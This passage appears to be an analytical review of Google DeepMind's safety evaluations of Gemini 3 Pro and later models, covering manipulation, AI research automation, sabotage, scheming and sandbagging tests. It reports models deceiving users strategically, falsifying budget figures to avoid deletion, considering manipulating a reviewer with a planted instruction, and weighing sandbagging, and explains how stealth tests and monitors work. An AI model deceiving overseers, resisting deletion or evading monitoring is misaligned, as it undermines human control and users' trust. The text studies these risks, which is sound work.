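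The researchers also did not address long-term reliance. Participants had one text conversation each, about subjects in which most had little at stake. The funds and supplements were fictitious, so participants could not have had settled opinions of them and may have been easier to sway than they would be about their own savings. Akbulut and colleagues say they left out contexts such as companionship, romance and mental health, as well as personalised techniques aimed at vulnerable people. They also did not test the model as a tool for writing propaganda. King says the company is working out how to study deeply held personal beliefs ethically, and plans to add audio, video, images and AI agents.

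Results also varied by country, and participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, their beliefs strengthened less often, but they were more willing to act or give up money. The November test used British participants, so it could not have shown these differences.

On the evidence available, the verdict seems reasonable for short conversations. The CCL requires a model to change behaviour as well as beliefs, and behaviour changed much less. When given manipulative instructions, the model raised the share of people who staked their bonus by about ten percentage points compared with the cards. It raised the share who donated by less than three points, which may have been chance. But a model can talk to millions of people, and Akbulut and colleagues warn that minor harm to individuals may amount to large-scale harm to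 society. Google DeepMind hasn't explained how it gets from a ten-point shift in an experiment to an estimate of expected harm, and that step determines whether a model has reached the CCL.

### Verdicts on later models

In February 2026, a month before the large study came out, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro was also below the alert threshold for manipulation. It tested the model in Deep Think mode and found a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for belief change, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. It did not report a baseline or any result for behaviour.

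The lack of any increase is striking because the new model was much stronger in other ways. Its score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, rose from 31.1% to 77.1%. Perhaps better reasoning doesn't help much in changing a stranger's mind in one conversation. Or the test may be unable to detect an improvement, for instance because nobody could have persuaded the remaining people in a short chat. The company would need to rule out the second explanation before treating the unchanged score as evidence that the risk hasn't grown.

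Google DeepMind's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon has about 15 pages on manipulation, compared with about three in the Gemini 3 Pro report. The newer report covers manipulation at greater length than either CBRN weapons or cyber attacks, and includes a section on independent external testing for manipulation.

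## Could the model automate or speed up AI research?

Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro could neither take over its AI researchers' work nor substantially speed it up. It based the first finding mainly on five engineering tasks and inferred the second from the first. The first finding is convincing, but the company didn't publish the evidence needed to support the second.

Automation and acceleration have separate critical capability levels (CCLs). The automation level requires a model to do all the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities at about the same cost, so a model that could replace a team but cost ten times as much would not qualify. The acceleration level requires that people have already used the model to speed up AI progress substantially.

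Google DeepMind recommends its strictest security for the automation level because someone with enough computing power and unrestricted access to such a model might soon build AI far more powerful than the other CCLs describe.

### Four threat models

Google DeepMind names four main ways in which AI that does AI research could cause harm:

- Malicious actors could develop dangerous AI more easily, which would weaken existing controls.
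- Laboratories could come to depend on AI they have no good reason to trust, and a capable assistant could subtly subvert their work.
- Some countries or companies could automate research much sooner than others, which could destabilise international relations or concentrate economic power.
- AI could advance faster than the people and institutions overseeing it can respond.

The company reduced these scenarios to two capabilities, automation and acceleration. It expects them to appear together, but gave each its own CCL because either could increase some of the risks by itself.

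The second scenario doesn't fit either level well. A laboratory could let a model write a third of its code and check the results only lightly. The model wouldn't have replaced any team, and progress might be barely faster, but the model would have many opportunities to do damage. The CCLs could miss that kind of dependence, which is one reason the external sabotage tests matter.

### How RE-Bench produces a score

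The company's main evidence is the model's performance on five of the seven RE-Bench tasks, which each take a human engineer several hours. It left out one task that involves training GPT-2, an early language model, to answer questions, and another that involves building scaffolding for programming contest problems. In one of the five, Optimize LLM Foundry, the model has to speed up a script that gives a language model extra training.

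Gemini 3 Pro had 32 hours per task, split into 16 two-hour attempts. The score for each task is the best result of the 16, on a scale where a human-written solution scores 1.

The best score from a single set of 16 attempts depends partly on luck, so the company ran 24 attempts and estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping. It repeatedly drew 16 attempts at random from the 24 and recorded the best score in each draw. The confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these best scores.

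An invented example shows how much rare successes can raise the score under this method. Suppose 22 of the 24 runs score 0.4, one scores 0.9 and one scores 1.3. The average is only 0.46. Suppose also that each draw of 16 runs can pick the same run more than once, as is usual in bootstrapping. The chance that a draw includes the 1.3 is then 1 − (23/24)^16, or about 49%. In another 26% of draws the best score is 0.9, and in the remaining 25% it is 0.4. The average of the best scores is about 0.97, so a model that usually scores less than half as well as the human-written solution almost matches it.

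As with the hacking challenges, this is fair when a user could also try many times and keep the best result, such as the fastest version of a script. (The method also rewards luck, and in one transcript the model planned an extra scoring run in the hope of a lucky result.)

In the Scaling Law Experiment, unlike the other four tasks, the model can't see its scores. Scaling laws use experiments with small models to predict how a larger one will perform. Someone with 16 such predictions wouldn't know which was best, so the company averages all the runs instead of taking the highest score. A higher score on this task therefore means the model's average attempt improved, while a few exceptional runs could account for a gain on the other four.

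The confidence intervals for those four tasks can't reflect a better result that the model might have produced with more attempts, because no draw can contain a score higher than the best of the 24 runs. An approach that works in one run out of 20 has about a 29% chance of never appearing in 24 runs. The two-hour limit could also hide abilities that show only in longer work, although it suits a model that tends to get stuck and does better after a fresh start.

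### The results

Gemini 3 Pro scored roughly twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on the Scaling Law Experiment and Optimize LLM Foundry tasks. It performed about the same as they did on the other three tasks.

In November 2025, Google DeepMind described Gemini 3 Pro's combined score as "substantially below" the alert threshold. It published the score itself in February 2026, giving an average of 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode. It reported that the newer model was also below the threshold.

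If the company didn't change the secret alert threshold or the scoring in the meantime, these figures mean the threshold is above 1.27. A model can therefore beat the human-written solutions by more than a quarter on average without setting off an alert.

Zvi Mowshowitz reads the November results as showing that Gemini 3 Pro beat the human reference on two of the five tasks. The later average of 1.04 is consistent with his reading, since it requires at least one score above 1. But "beat" means only that the model's best attempts, or its average attempt on the Scaling Law Experiment, did better than one human-written solution, not that the model would usually do better than an engineer. These also aren't necessarily the two tasks on which Gemini 3 Pro improved most, because a score can double and still be below 1.

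### Is a score of 1.04 low?

Google DeepMind reasons that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so it thinks a model is unlikely to speed up AI progress meaningfully as long as scores on the benchmark "remain low".

This argument is partly convincing for automation. A model that fails at one necessary part of a job, however narrow, can't do the whole job. But an average of 1.04 is hard to call a failure, because it means the model's results on these tasks were about as good as the human-written solutions.

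The verdict on automation is still probably right, but mainly because RE-Bench is so different from the job of a research team. Each RE-Bench task gives the model a clear goal and ends after two hours. A research team has to decide which questions are worth asking, notice when an experiment is misleading, and keep a project going for months. Nothing in the published results suggests that Gemini 3 Pro could do all of that without people. The company would also have to show comparable costs, which it doesn't report for the benchmark. The model's score adds little support for the verdict, and a higher score wouldn't have weakened the case much.

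The benchmark's narrowness weakens the company's argument about acceleration, because a model could do badly on these five tasks and still save researchers a great deal of time by finding errors in code, summarising papers or preparing data.

### From no automation to no acceleration

The company concludes that Gemini 3 Pro "is not yet capable of substantially accelerating the rate of AI progress". The only reason it gives is that the model is below the warning threshold for automation. The conclusion would follow only if a model had to come close to replacing a research team before it could make one much faster.

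A calculation shows why that isn't generally true. If a share s of the work is done k times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job is done 1 / (1 − s + s/k) times as fast. Suppose a model makes some of a team's work three times as fast. If that is 20% of the work, the team works 1.15 times as fast, rising to 1.5 times at 50% and twice as fast at 75%. The model hasn't replaced anyone in these cases, and people may still be making every important decision.

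The same formula also partly supports the company. Researchers spend part of a project waiting for models to train, and an assistant that writes code faster doesn't shorten the wait. If waiting takes up 60% of a project and nothing can reduce it, even an infinitely fast assistant would make the project only 1.67 times faster. A "substantial" change in the pace of AI progress might therefore require a model that can do nearly everything, including finding ways to run fewer experiments. In that case the two levels would be close together, and the automation threshold might give warning of both. The automation threshold is also an alert threshold, so it should be some way below full automation.

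But Google offers no evidence for this claim about how its research works. The claim also fits poorly with the company's decision to have two CCLs, since the second level would add little if no model could substantially accelerate research without nearing automation. In the framework, Google DeepMind writes that it expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". RE-Bench tests a model with simple scaffolding on separate tasks, which leaves out most of what such a system would add.

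*When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, gives a reason to look at those systems directly. It reports on an expert workshop held in July 2025 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and describes AI as an increasingly integral part of research at leading AI companies. Some observers see this as a step towards fully automated research, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Testing whether a model can work alone doesn't settle that disagreement, because researchers were already working with AI.

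### The missing evidence from inside Google

Google could have checked its inference against how much AI is speeding up its own research. Version 3.0 of the framework allows Google to use that evidence to judge how close a model is to these CCLs.

Google DeepMind has a good argument for this exception. Its tests for most dangerous capabilities have to allow for outsiders who might work harder than the company to get the most out of a model, but it doesn't expect anyone to try significantly harder than it does to use the model for AI research. If Google's researchers, who have every reason to use the model well, aren't working much faster, other groups probably aren't either.

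The November report contains no evidence on whether Gemini 3 Pro sped up Google DeepMind's own research. Google DeepMind doesn't say how many of its researchers used the model before release, what they used it for or how much time they thought it saved. It could have compared similar projects with and without the model, or reported how long it took to get from an idea to a finished experiment.

None of these measurements would have been conclusive. People can misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and AI progress also depends on computing power and the number of researchers, so it would be hard to say how much of any speed-up came from the model. A company may also have commercial reasons to keep such figures private. But the CCL depends on whether use of the model *has* accelerated AI progress, and even rough internal data would be more direct evidence of that than a five-task benchmark.

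The model had been available outside Google for less than a day when the company published its assessment, so there was little outside use to examine. Google could reasonably make a preliminary judgement at launch and check it a few months later.

### Could the model sabotage AI research?

The external testers in this area examined whether Gemini 3 Pro could cause a catastrophe by sabotaging AI research. They considered a model that secretly pursues its own aims while a company uses it to develop its successors. Such a model might corrupt the work and make the next generation less safe.

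They found Gemini 3 Pro better at this than earlier Gemini models, but it didn't consistently succeed at complex sabotage with many steps. They concluded that it was unlikely to be able to cause catastrophic harm by itself in this way when used inside the company. Google DeepMind reports that its own experts agreed, because the model couldn't yet reliably carry out complex sabotage from start to finish without someone intervening.

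The model's inconsistency at sabotage is a strong protection if failed attempts usually expose it, because it would probably be caught before doing much damage. But if failed sabotage looks like an ordinary bug, the model could keep trying. Google DeepMind doesn't report the success rate, the detection rate, or the size of the increase over earlier models. Outsiders can't easily ask the testers either, because the company doesn't name them, as Mowshowitz complains.

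Gemini 3 Pro had hardly improved on three of the five RE-Bench tasks, but its ability to sabotage research had grown. The sabotage finding is more useful than the benchmark for judging the danger of depending on untrusted AI, because engineering scores alone would have given an incomplete picture of that risk.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon

In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested in Deep Think mode, averaged 1.27 and remained below the alert threshold. Its most striking result was on Optimize LLM Foundry, where it cut the script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human-written solution.

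Google DeepMind describes this as double the human score, which is true of the speed. The effect of this result on the average depends on how the company converts seconds into points. If the model scored 2, its average on the other four tasks was about 1.09, not far above Gemini 3 Pro's overall average. If points are instead based on seconds saved, the model scored only 1.23, because it saved 253 seconds and the human solution saved 206. The other four tasks would then average about 1.28, which would mean a much broader improvement.

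In version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, Google DeepMind kept the wording of both CCLs but changed which internal uses need approval if a model reaches one. Version 3.0 required a review before "large scale" use inside the company, while version 3.1 requires one before "high-risk" use. The new wording better fits the sabotage scenario, in which a few copies of a model with access to sensitive research could do more harm than thousands answering routine questions, but it also leaves Google to decide what counts as high-risk.

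By October 2026, Google DeepMind was treating acceleration as a separate question. In its report on Gemini 4 Argon, the company found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, but also found that some components of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. Together, these findings imply that Argon was below both ML R&D levels.

The order of events gives some support to the inference from November 2025. If parts of the work are becoming automated but research as a whole is still not significantly faster, acceleration may require more automation than the simple calculation suggests, perhaps because the remaining human work or the wait for experiments slows the whole process. But this evidence is about Google's research in late 2026, and in November 2025 the company had only assumed that the two levels were linked in this way.

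## What did the misalignment tests measure?

Google DeepMind's misalignment tests measured whether Gemini 3 Pro would be good at scheming, not whether it was inclined to. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend. The company found that the model lacked the necessary abilities. External testers looked at inclination and found that the model had a substantial tendency to deceive people in some circumstances. Google DeepMind replied that a model so poor at scheming was very unlikely to do severe harm.

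### Two levels of instrumental reasoning

A model reaches instrumental reasoning level 1 when it has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without added safeguards, the company can't rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". Situational awareness here means working out and using relevant details of the setting where the model runs, and stealth means getting around basic oversight. To rule this out, as with CBRN weapons, the company needs evidence that the model would fail, not just a lack of evidence that it would succeed.

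A level 2 model could still do this while people or software monitored its outputs, including its scratchpad, the working notes it writes before answering. Google DeepMind reported no separate test for level 2, because a model that has not reached level 1 cannot have reached level 2.

### The inability argument

The tests come from a 2025 paper by Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who used them to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe because it would be bad at scheming. A team from outside the company examined that argument over three months. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe its structure, which comes down to three steps:

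1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both basic situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans.
2. The model does badly on tests of these abilities, so it lacks at least one of them.
3. The model therefore couldn't cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

The argument is valid, because if severe harm requires both situational awareness and stealth, a model that lacks either one can't cause it. A model could therefore pass every situational awareness test and still count as safe if it was poor at stealth. The company also doesn't have to prove that the model has good goals, which is harder. Barrett and colleagues praise the argument for this, and for being more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a model.

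Phuong and colleagues considered harm from sabotage of code, research and decisions. They set the threshold for stealth by comparing AI with employees. They reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the companies they work for, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill.

That bar doesn't quite match the CCL. Level 1 requires a model to get around "basic oversight mechanisms", which presumably takes less skill than the best humans have. A model could therefore reach level 1 and still count as safe under the inability argument. Google DeepMind used the same tests for both purposes and didn't explain how the two standards relate.

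### The tests and the scores

The 11 situational awareness tests measure whether a model can reason about itself as a program running in a particular setting, and act on that reasoning. Often it has to realise that it could have more options than it started with. In "Max Tokens", for example, the model's settings allow only short outputs but its task needs a longer one, so it has to recognise that the settings are the obstacle and change them. Other tests involve logs, approved directories, a faulty tool, the size of the model's context (how much text it can take in at once) and the frequency of oversight.

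The stealth tests give the model a devious objective and measure whether it can achieve it without raising suspicion. In "Strategic Rule Breaking", the model works as a customer support agent and could resolve more requests by ignoring the rules. A separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them, so a high score depends on understanding how the checks work. Google DeepMind also names the stealth tests Cover Your Tracks, Classifier Evasion and Oversight Pattern.

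Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of the 11 situational awareness tests and 1 of the 4 stealth tests. Its scores were broadly similar to those of the Gemini 2.5 models, and in many cases lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. It made notable gains on the tests involving logs and approved directories, but did much worse than the Gemini 2.5 models on the Oversight Pattern test.

The company says in its account of the threat model that it used five stealth tests, but it counts four in the methodology and results. It doesn't explain whether it dropped a test or made a typing error. A fifth result would have made the score 1 of 5 or 2 of 5, which probably wouldn't have changed the verdict.

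The drop on Oversight Pattern is hard to interpret. The newer model is stronger in most other ways, so it probably hasn't lost the underlying skill. It may have approached the task differently, or the test may have suited it less well. Either explanation would weaken an argument from inability, which treats a low score as evidence that the model can't do something.

Google DeepMind ran these tests, like those for CBRN weapons, on an earlier version of the model, and relied on general benchmarks to apply the results to the final version. This is less reassuring for stealth than for broad skills such as coding, because late training could change how a model behaves under oversight without much changing its benchmark scores.

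### What counts as solving a test?

Every model except Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had 50 attempts at each test, but Google DeepMind doesn't define "solved". In the cyber tests, one success was enough to count a test as solved. The misalignment tests seem to require consistent success, because in February 2026 the company wrote of tests that no earlier model could "consistently solve".

As with sabotage of AI research, a model's inconsistency protects people only if its failed attempts tend to expose it. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, that overseers catch the model with probability c, and that otherwise the model can try again. Its chance of succeeding before anyone catches it is p / (p + c). If p is 2% and overseers catch half of all attempts, that chance is about 4%. If p stays at 2% but overseers catch only 2% of attempts, the chance rises to 50%.

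The company published normalised scores for each test, but it didn't say how often the model failed without being noticed.

### The external deception finding

The external testers put Gemini 3 Pro in situations where it could gain an advantage through deception, scheming or sabotage. Some tests measured whether it would deceive a user or developer about what it had done. Others imitated AI research inside a company and measured whether the model would sabotage the work when nobody was monitoring it.

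The misalignment tests found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google DeepMind doesn't describe the circumstances or say how often the model deceived people in them. It also doesn't separately report whether the model tried to sabotage research when unmonitored. The sabotage finding in the report's machine learning section is about how well the model could sabotage research.

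The company's specialists accepted that such deception could occur in rare situations when the model acts as an agent, carrying out tasks for users. They described the likely consequences as "user experience impacts" and considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was too weak at stealth and situational awareness.

This reply doesn't contradict the finding, since a model can be inclined to deceive but bad at it. A developer might expect no severe harm from scheming because its model shows no inclination to deceive, or because the model lacks the ability to scheme effectively. With Gemini 3 Pro, the first reason was weaker, and the company relied more heavily on the second.

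"User experience impacts" also seems too mild. An agent that falsely reports finishing a security check could do real damage to a business. It might not need much stealth, because a busy customer may see only the report, whereas external testers can presumably compare it with what the agent did. Mowshowitz similarly writes that even rare and unstrategic deception can do a lot of practical harm to the model's users. He thinks Gemini 3 Pro is "seriously misaligned in many ways", mainly meaning that it tells users what it expects them to approve of instead of what is true.

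### Does severe harm require stealth?

Mowshowitz would rename the misalignment section because stealth and situational awareness make a misaligned model more dangerous but don't show whether a model is misaligned. He is right, but the inability argument doesn't depend on the section's name.

His more serious objection is that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, without being capable of stealth or situational awareness. He agrees with Google that Gemini 3 Pro poses no catastrophic risk, but doubts that its lack of these abilities is the reason. He writes that if a highly capable model were severely misaligned but lacked both abilities, he still "would not expect this to go well for us".

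Google's best answer is that people would notice an openly misbehaving model and shut it down. That works if they notice in time and can stop it. Barrett and colleagues give two examples in which ordinary controls failed without any deception. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In July 2024, a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In both cases, the software did damage because it had access to a powerful system and the usual checks failed.

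These examples undermine the comparison with employees. Phuong and colleagues assumed that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, but a single bad change at CrowdStrike caused it. Reviewers who can miss an accidental fault can also miss a deliberate one that looks accidental, and a model wouldn't need exceptional stealth to exploit that.

The examples don't refute the whole argument, though. Knight Capital's loss falls below Barrett and colleagues' threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Google DeepMind has elsewhere described severe harm as significant harm to humanity, and even the CrowdStrike failure may not qualify. Neither accident weakened people's long-term control, which is the concern behind the instrumental reasoning CCLs. A model trying to gain lasting control would probably have to hide its intentions for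 much longer.

Mowshowitz's objection therefore refutes the claim that a model without stealth can't cause any severe harm, but it is weaker against the narrower claim that such a model would fail at a prolonged secret campaign. The external sabotage tests better support Google's conclusion about Gemini 3 Pro. The model couldn't consistently complete complex sabotage in those tests, which limits the damage it could do through either accident-like sabotage or elaborate scheming.

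### How much do failed tests prove?

Barrett and colleagues judged the test results for Gemini 2.5 Pro by asking how much more likely the results would be if the model lacked the dangerous abilities than if it had them. They found moderate support for the claim that the model did not reliably show the abilities on these tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in real use.

They didn't publish numbers because they considered them too subjective, but an invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance, before testing, that a model has dangerous stealth, and that a model without it would score poorly on the tests 90% of the time. If a model with it would score poorly only 2% of the time, a poor score lowers the chance to about 0.2%. If it would score poorly 30% of the time, because the tests are narrow or artificial, the chance falls only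 to about 3.6%.

Barrett and colleagues give several reasons why a dangerous model might still do badly. The set of situational awareness tests is narrow. The stealth tests overlap, so four of them provide less evidence than four independent tests would. The model might also have underperformed deliberately, which Phuong and colleagues hadn't ruled out. Google DeepMind looked for signs of this in Gemini 3 Pro and reported finding none.

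Another difficulty is that a model in real use may be given information that a test requires it to discover. A coding agent may have access to a company's documents, its monitoring software and a memory of earlier sessions. Even a model that shows little situational awareness in a short test could learn a lot about its surroundings from these. Barrett and colleagues argue that the safety case should therefore cover the whole system, including its tools, memory and human supervisors, and not just the model.

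The argument was also about use inside the company, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro to the public. Google can't control how closely customers supervise their agents, as it can with its own. The comparison with well-supervised employees is weakest when a customer gives an agent broad access and rarely checks its work.

Developers also can't assume that models will continue to lack these abilities. Situational awareness makes agents more useful, and stealth draws on planning, creativity and an understanding of other minds, all of which companies are trying to improve. Phuong and colleagues expected their argument to hold for immediate successors within four months. Gemini 3 Pro came out about six months after their paper, so Google DeepMind was right to repeat the tests.

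The reviewers applied a strict standard. They set out to show that the system wasn't safe, and they judged the argument as if it supported a high-stakes release, though they weren't sure Google had used it that way. The release of Gemini 3 Pro didn't formally depend on these tests. But the reviewers' doubts still matter, because Google used the tests to dismiss the risk of severe harm from the deception finding.

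### From Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon

Part of the evidence for inability weakened in February 2026, when Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, in Deep Think mode, almost always solved three situational awareness tests that no earlier model had solved consistently.

| Tests | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Deep Think mode) |
|---|---|---|
| All situational awareness tests | 3 of 11 solved | Stronger overall; no total given |
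| Max Tokens, context size, oversight frequency | Not consistently solved | Almost 100% success |
| Stealth tests | 1 of 4 solved | Similar to Gemini 3 Pro |

The company placed the new model below the alert threshold because its results on the other situational awareness tests were inconsistent. The company hadn't mentioned an alert threshold for misalignment in November, and it still didn't say what the threshold was. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, complains that the company reported impressive results in this area without giving details.

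Inconsistency is not very reassuring when the argument requires only "basic" situational awareness. A model may already have that if it reliably understands some important facts about its setting. The case for Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore rested mostly on its stealth scores, which come from very few tests.

Two months later, in version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind replaced the two instrumental reasoning CCLs with a tracked capability level for stealth and situational awareness. The company dropped Level 2 and now classes a model that might significantly undermine human control as a significant risk rather than a severe one. It relies on its CCLs for machine learning research to cover severe harm from misalignment.

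At this level, Google must periodically assess the risks of high-risk uses inside the company, such as building security systems or automating AI research. The assessment may consider the model's inclinations as well as its abilities and the defences against it. This partly answers Mowshowitz, because what a model tends to do can now affect the decision. Google may also accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have dangerous inclinations. That would have been hard to argue for Gemini 3 Pro after the external deception finding.

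Inclinations are hard to measure too, because they can depend on how testers describe a situation. According to a reader's comment on the Alignment Forum post *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, an automated investigator found that Gemini models committed less sabotage when phrases such as "a powerful agentic AI" were removed from the scenario. Some of the sabotage may therefore have been a response to dramatic wording.

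By October 2026, Google DeepMind was assessing models' inclinations directly. Its Gemini 4 Argon report has about 30 pages on loss of control, compared with about four on misalignment in the Gemini 3 Pro report. The company checked Argon against the capability levels and also assessed its alignment, including specification gaming (meeting the letter of an instruction while defeating its purpose), cheating and overreach. The report also gives the key assumptions behind the overall risk assessment and describes monitoring and prevention measures as part of AI control, which aims to limit the damage a model can do even if it is misaligned.

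## Can the test results be trusted?

Google DeepMind's verdicts depend heavily on things Gemini 3 Pro failed to do, such as completing a simulated cyber attack or breaking rules without getting caught. The company concluded that the model failed because it lacked the ability. But a model may also fail because the test is faulty or because the testers didn't bring out its full ability. It might even recognise the test and underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The company took steps against all of these problems and found no sandbagging. However, it published few details of its checks, and its search for sandbagging relied largely on the model's written reasoning.

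### Faults in the tests

In each area, Google DeepMind sampled records of the model's work and looked for spurious failures, which are caused by the test rather than the model. Staff read some records and used Gemini to speed up the sorting. When the model acted as an agent, an automated check looked for 12 failure modes. The company names three: hallucination (making things up), problems with calling tools, and error messages from the test environment.

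An error message may mean that a server broke and the run should not count. A hallucination is usually the model's own mistake, so a run that fails because of one may deserve to count. The company doesn't say how many runs it flagged, what it did with them, or whether it had to repair any tests.

Faults in a test matter most when the score is zero. If a fault made one of the 13 newer hacking challenges impossible, the result would still be 0 of 13, so nobody could detect the fault from the score. A developer can rule this out by having a person solve every challenge first, but Google doesn't mention doing so.

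### Getting the best out of the model

The company worked hard to draw out the model's abilities. Its software made the model summarise what it had just learned and check its plan before each action. If a command was badly formed, the software returned the error and let the model try again, up to five times, so that one such mistake would not end a run. In the cyber tests, the model also had many attempts and extra tools.

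The report doesn't compare this setup with others, which would show how much a better one might add. Hopman, Elstner and colleagues found in *Understanding when and why agents scheme* that small changes can have large effects. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a budget task in which it could falsify figures to avoid its own deletion, and it did so in 3% of runs. When they added an instruction from Comet, a commercial AI browser, the rate rose to 59%. Removing one file-editing tool then cut it to 7%, but removing every tool raised it to 63%. Although these figures measure inclination rather than ability, they make it risky to generalise from one setup to a slightly different one.

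Refusals could also lower a score. A CCL describes a model without added safeguards, but developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and a model that declines can appear less capable than it is. Google DeepMind doesn't say whether it tested a version without that training or how it counted refusals. This matters most for CBRN weapons, where the verdict relied on the lack of detail in the model's answers. The model may have been unable to give the details, or it may have been trained to leave them out.

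### Tests on an earlier version

Much of the evidence comes from what the company calls a "similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro.

| Evidence | Version tested |
|---|---|
| Published CBRN multiple-choice scores | Final |
| Full set of CBRN tests | Earlier, with limited extra tests on the final version |
| Hard single-task hacking challenges | Final |
| Published manipulation and ML R&D results | Final |
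| Situational awareness and stealth tests | Earlier |
| All external safety tests | Earlier |

One practical reason to test earlier versions of a model is that expert testing takes time and the model keeps changing until shortly before release. If the company tested only the final version, it would have to delay the launch or rush the testing.

As with the stealth tests, the general benchmarks Google used to link the two versions are weak evidence of how likely a model is to deceive people, refuse requests or suspect that it is being tested. The external testers' finding about strategic deception therefore applies to the earlier version, and the released model might deceive people more or less often.

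Google DeepMind doesn't say how much training separated the two versions. It could have repeated a few of the stealth tests on the final model, as it did with some of the CBRN tests.

### Did the model know it was being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Google DeepMind's staff looked for it by reading transcripts, and in a number of them Gemini 3 Pro clearly recognised that it was a language model in an artificial setting. The company quotes several excerpts but doesn't say how common such passages were.

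In an easier version of the Max Tokens test, the model wrote that its instructions were "likely a test of my ability to modify my own environment". In Cover Your Tracks, an email the model had just sent was timestamped two hours after the scenario's current time. The model reasoned that this "might be a simulation artifact" and continued without mentioning it. In another stealth test, it considered whether the reviewer checking its work was a language model that it could manipulate with a planted instruction.

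The faulty tool test shows how a model's awareness of being tested could lower its score even if it doesn't intend to underperform. The model had a calculator that gave wrong answers, and considered whether to repair it. It reasoned that "usually in these environments" it is best to accept a tool's strange results, because a later check may depend on them. If the test rewards repairing the tool, as seems likely, a model could lose points by guessing wrongly what the testers wanted.

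The company also searched the model's outputs from the later stages of training, partly with automated tools. It found at least one example of evaluation awareness, in which the model described a long conversation as possibly just a test of whether it remembered the first instruction. When a task seemed contradictory or impossible, the outputs sometimes expressed frustration in very emotional terms. In one case the model wrote "My trust in reality is fading" and added a text drawing of someone flipping a table.

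Such passages don't show that the model has feelings, and the company describes this search as early work. It is concerned that a model already aware of oversight during training may be more likely to learn to sandbag, because training can reinforce whatever the model does at that stage.

### The search for sandbagging

The company ran automated checks for sandbagging in every area. Staff also read transcripts from the ML R&D and misalignment tests and found no examples of it.

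In one excerpt from the Classifier Evasion stealth test, two of the model's outputs had already looked suspicious, and one more would end the run. The model wrote, "Maybe I should 'sandbag' and just finish the primary tasks", but then decided to pursue its secret goal after all. This comes close to sandbagging the evaluation, but the model was being cautious about getting caught within the scenario, not trying to hide an ability from the testers. If it had given up the secret goal, the score would have shown only a failure, and someone would have had to read the transcript to learn that the model had stopped trying.

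The lack of examples is stronger evidence against sandbagging if reviewers read many transcripts and could recognise it in them. If they read n independent transcripts and find no cases, the true rate is probably below about 3/n, at 95% confidence. If they can recognise only a share d of the cases, the limit rises to 3/(n × d). For 1,000 transcripts, the limit is 0.3% if they can recognise every case and 3% if they can recognise only one in ten. Google DeepMind doesn't say how many transcripts were read, and nobody knows what share of cases reviewers would recognise.

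The company could estimate d by instructing a model to sandbag and counting how many cases its reviewers catch, but it doesn't report such a test. Li, Phuong and Siegel reported in 2025 that language models can covertly sandbag on capability tests even when a monitor reads their reasoning, so the reviewers could miss cases.

The scores are better evidence against widespread sandbagging. A model hiding its hacking skills would be unlikely to have solved 11 of 12 hard challenges and set off an alert. Gemini 3 Pro also openly considered cheating and manipulating reviewers in the stealth tests, which is odd behaviour for a model trying to look harmless. It might still have held back in only one area, but nothing published suggests that it did.

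### What the readability figures measure

Because the search relied on the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, Google DeepMind also examined how readable that reasoning was. Its staff read examples and used two measures from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025). Another language model grades the reasoning from 0 to 4 on both legibility (whether the user could follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the steps needed to reach the answer).

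The company reports that 99.98% of Gemini 3 Pro's transcripts appeared comprehensible and 99.85% appeared informative about the output. It says there was no drop from the previous generation. Emmons and colleagues had given Gemini 2.5 Pro average grades of 99.81% for legibility and 99.38% for coverage. All four figures are close to the maximum, but the two sets may not be directly comparable because one gives shares of transcripts and the other gives average grades.

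Neither measure tests faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects what actually caused the answer. If a model ranked job applicants by age but wrote a clear argument about their experience, the argument would be legible and might seem complete, but it would be a false explanation of the ranking. Emmons and colleagues say nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can fully interpret what happens inside a model.

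An example in their grading instructions shows the difference. The reasoning includes a correct derivation that the longest side of a triangle is 5, but then replaces this with 2.92 because of an invented "Newton's law of triangles". The model's final answer is still 5. The reasoning gets full marks on both measures because it contains the steps leading to 5, even though someone who read it to the end would expect the answer to be 2.92.

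Google DeepMind's case for faithfulness therefore also depends on how it trained the model. It first trained Gemini 3 Pro on reasoning examples that other models had written. It then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, and penalized long reasoning. Apart from "some minor exceptions", which the report doesn't describe, no other rewards depended on the reasoning text. The model thus had little direct incentive to write reasoning that looked safe but was untrue.

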